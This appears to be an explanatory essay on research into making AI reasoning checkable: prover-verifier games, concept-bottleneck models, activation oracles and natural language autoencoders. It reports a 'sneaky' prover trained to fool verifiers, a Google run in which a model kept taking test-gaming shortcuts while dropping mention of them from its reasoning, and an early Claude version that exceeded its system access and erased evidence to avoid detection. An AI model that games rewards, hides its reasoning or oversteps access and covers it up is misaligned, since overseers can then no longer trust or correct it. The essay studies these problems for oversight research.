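*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first showed that rewarding only correct answers can make solutions harder to check. The researchers trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and, late in training, became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They made nearly twice as many errors on the more optimised solutions as on less optimised ones, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

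The proposed remedy is a game between a strong model, the prover, and a weak one, the verifier, which in the main experiment had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. An instruction tells the prover to be either helpful, writing correct solutions that convince the verifier, or sneaky, writing wrong ones that do. Each round has two steps:

1. The researchers train the verifier to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using examples from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
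2. They train the prover against that verifier, with a reward that depends on its role.

Both models restart from their original state in each round, so only the verifier's examples change. The table shows the reward for a solution that the verifier scores 2 points above the average for that problem and role, and for one it scores at or below that average.

| Solution | Helpful role | Sneaky role |
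|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2 points above average | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong, 2 points above average | −2 | +2 |
| Correct or wrong, not above average | −1 | −1 |

A sneaky solution that fools the verifier in one round becomes a training example for the verifier in the next, so the same trick stops working. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.

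The helpful prover's solutions also became easier for people to check. In nearly 16,000 judgements by 75 contractors, the contractors' accuracy and speed improved from round to round, and by the end they matched those for the original model's solutions. This was encouraging because no person had rated the solutions for clarity during training.

However, the helpful prover gained only half as much accuracy as a model rewarded for correct answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the two final accuracies as 60 and 80 per cent, which would mean that the original model started at about 40.

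The sneaky prover also seemed to get better at fooling people. In a pilot study, ten contractors judged its solutions from later rounds less accurately. Kirchner and colleagues warn that tiredness or practice may have affected this result, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month.

The size of the verifier also mattered. The game ran similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but also hard to read. Poor settings may explain both failures, but Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check anything. If so, the method could stop working as the gap between models and their overseers grows. Nobody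 knows what size of verifier best stands in for a person.

### A separate model to write the explanation

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that part of the tax arose because the model had to use the same text to solve a problem and to explain its solution. Kim and Lee separated the two tasks. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, then froze it and trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a weaker verifier could check them. As in the original game, a sneaky translator tried to defend wrong answers.

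The solver got 57.0 per cent of 1,024 test problems right and the translator 56.9 per cent, so the tax almost disappeared. A prover trained by a version of the older method reached only 22.3 per cent. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may account for much of its low score. Their models were small (7 billion parameters for the solver and 1.5 billion for the verifier), and they didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check.

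Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same final answer as the solver, and 99.8 per cent of translations did. A translation can still reach that answer by a different argument from the solver's. In mathematics this doesn't affect correctness, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on the idea that led to it. A solver could therefore use a machine-native concept to find an answer, and a translator could prove it in familiar steps.

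That only works where familiar steps are enough. Anyone can play through AlphaZero's continuation after Qc1, but deciding whether White is better at the end may require the same unfamiliar judgement that led to the move. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but can't justify in words. Both methods also need known answers for training, and neither shows why a model chose its answer. They are more useful for checking whether a solution is right than for finding out what the model is trying to do.

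### Google's accidental penalty

Training the chain of thought itself also risks teaching a model to hide its intentions, as Kirchner and colleagues mentioned in 2024. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that provides some evidence of this. The run included a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

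*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details of the run, which was small and didn't contribute to any released model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

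If we treat the 26 per cent increase as a rise in the number of shortcuts, 100 shortcuts at the start become 126 at the end. The number the model takes without mentioning them rises from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentions falls only from 89 to 80. An overseer who judged the model by how often it used words like "hack" would think that cheating had fallen by more than half.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Other researchers have suspected that similar pressure makes some models' reasoning clear, and this comparison shows how large the effect can be.

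Readable text can be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't report the considerations that produced the answer. Suppose a model adds a table so that it can print the expected answers, but writes, "I'll add a table of common cases to make this faster." The sentence is easy to understand and would get full marks for legibility, but it conceals the reason for the table. If training penalizes text that admits to a shortcut, a model can avoid the penalty equally well by giving up the shortcut or by leaving out the admission, and leaving out the admission may be easier to learn.

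Some models may be especially good at leaving things out of their chain of thought. Cheng points out that in October 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, still scored higher than any current model on a test of how well models control what they write there. Nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet.

The same problem would probably arise if developers penalised foreign wording. A model trained not to write "watchers" in o3's sense could stop using the word but keep the concept. Its reasoning would look more human, and the overseer would lose the only visible sign of an unfamiliar concept. Google cites the incident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

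### Building named concepts into a model

Another approach builds the concepts into the network, so that an overseer doesn't depend on what the model writes. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes such a model, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. The company started with hundreds of millions of descriptive tags for millions of documents, reduced them to just over 33,000 named concepts, and trained a system to label each passage of the training text with the concepts that appeared in it.

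An ordinary language model turns its last list of internal numbers, h, directly into scores for possible next words. Steerling-8B first splits the list into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of the directions for named concepts, and u is a similar sum for a much larger set of concepts that the model forms without labels. The residual, ε, is what remains. Because the final step is linear, the score for each word splits exactly into these three parts. If "bank" scores 6, an overseer might find that named concepts such as "Investing and Capital Markets" contributed 3 points, unnamed concepts 2 and the residual 1.

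The split alone doesn't force the model to use named concepts, because the three parts always add up to the original list. Guide Labs therefore trains the named part to match the labels, trains the unnamed part to capture what the named part misses, and randomly removes the residual during training so the model relies on it less.

To measure alignment with human concepts, Guide Labs finds the words whose scores each named concept raises most. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, these include "ISBN", "Publisher" and "Penguin". A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well the words fit the concept's name and description. The average rating rose with computation, although training did not directly reward it. Guide Labs' model also got better at detecting named concepts, and its named and unnamed parts overlapped less.

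This is some of the most direct evidence that models can become easier to understand as they grow, but its basis is narrower than the headline suggests. Guide Labs reports results across more than three orders of magnitude of computation. The small models with concepts covered only a 31-fold range, from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. Most of the remaining range comes from Steerling-8B, which needed about 6.5 × 10²² operations by a standard estimate (six per parameter per token), some 200 times as many as the largest of the small models.

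Part of the improvement may also come from using the same library of 33,000 concepts at every size. The concept module makes up about 89 per cent of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4 per cent of Steerling-8B. A very small network is bound to use many of the concepts badly, so some improvement with size is to be expected.

The alignment rating covers only named concepts, so it can't show whether M−H is growing. The company also measures the share of each prediction that comes from concepts rather than from the residual, but this share counts named and unnamed concepts together. In the "bank" example, it is 5/6, or 83 per cent, and it would be the same if named concepts contributed only 0.5 points and unnamed ones 4.5. The share could therefore rise while the model relies increasingly on concepts nobody has named.

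Guide Labs describes the drop in performance as small and constant across model sizes. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average for similar open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The company warns that its small concept models probably make the trend in performance look steeper than it would be at larger sizes, so the drop for a leading model is uncertain. Guide Labs also has an interest in the result because it develops these models, and it chose the concepts and measures itself.

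The main benefit for an overseer is being able to see when an unnamed concept contributes most of the score for an important word. The overseer can then collect other passages where the concept is active, and turn it down to see what changes. Guide Labs says this kind of steering works for unnamed concepts as well as named ones. But the overseer would still have to work out what the concept is.

A machine-native concept could also end up under a familiar name. For example, the strength of "risk" could come to carry extra information that helps the model predict text but has nothing to do with risk. Researchers call this concept leakage. Guide Labs reduces it by sometimes replacing the model's own concept strengths with the correct labels during training, though less often as training goes on. The split also applies only to the last step before the model produces a word. Earlier layers can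 compute with any concepts, so a list of the concepts that contributed to a word doesn't explain how the model arrived at them.

### Describing internal activity in plain language

Researchers can also leave the model as it is and train a second model to describe its activity. This doesn't reduce the first model's performance, but running the second one takes extra compute. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained models to take in another model's internal numbers and answer questions about them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the training questions have known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said or which words came next.

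An oracle that answers these questions correctly may still answer new ones incorrectly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle's answers don't show how certain it is, and that oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) adds that an oracle may be unable to put into words a concept that is present in the activity. So if an oracle doesn't mention a concept, an overseer can't conclude that the concept is absent.

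Natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method, don't need questions with known answers. One model, the verbaliser, turns a list of internal numbers into a short English description. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The verbaliser earns more reward the closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the usual score, the fraction of variance explained:

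FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average)

Both errors are sums of squared differences. If always guessing the average gives an error of 100 and the description reduces it to 30, the score is 0.7.

In principle, this can check a description even when no human word fits, because the verbaliser can use a long paraphrase and the score depends only on whether the paraphrase contains enough information. But the reconstructor may interpret the description differently from a person. Both models start as copies of the model under study, so they could develop shared machine-only synonyms, like Gemma's use of "lack" for brief answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that researchers first train both on summaries written by Claude, which should at least start them in ordinary English.

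The score can also be high when the description misses the decisive concept. If that concept accounts for only 1 per cent of the variation in the numbers, leaving it out lowers the score by about 0.01. The training also compares each description with a single set of numbers. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* points out that a description therefore does not have to rule out other explanations of the same activity.

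### Testing the descriptions

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested descriptions of a model's activity against facts they could check. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of someone writing in English. With almost every wording of the questions, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activity than from the text. The descriptions revealed information that the model contained but left out of its answers when asked directly.

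This is useful to an overseer, but the answers are all familiar concepts. A description might show that a writer's first language is probably Korean without identifying the patterns in the English that indicate it, and a machine-native concept would be found in those patterns.

The descriptions often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout made the descriptions vague, so they did it only briefly at the end of training.

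More training didn't always help either. Every test score improved sharply over the first 100 training steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about books' periods and the methods Qwen used on mathematics problems, probably because other details, such as the wording of the text, were more useful for rebuilding the numbers. A rising reconstruction score therefore doesn't mean that an overseer is learning more about the reasoning.

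The method also struggled to explain why a model gave an answer. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen 30 questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. A judge tried to tell from the method's description whether the square had influenced Qwen. Neither longer training nor an improved method made the judge much more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activity may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. They cite another study in which several such tools, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

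Anthropic, where Mossing works, already uses the method to check models before release. In one case, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions, the clean-up was an attempt to avoid detection. The descriptions were useful because they pointed to a concept every overseer has. None of Bazzani and Mossing's tests involves a concept that people lack, so the method's accuracy on machine-native concepts is still unknown.
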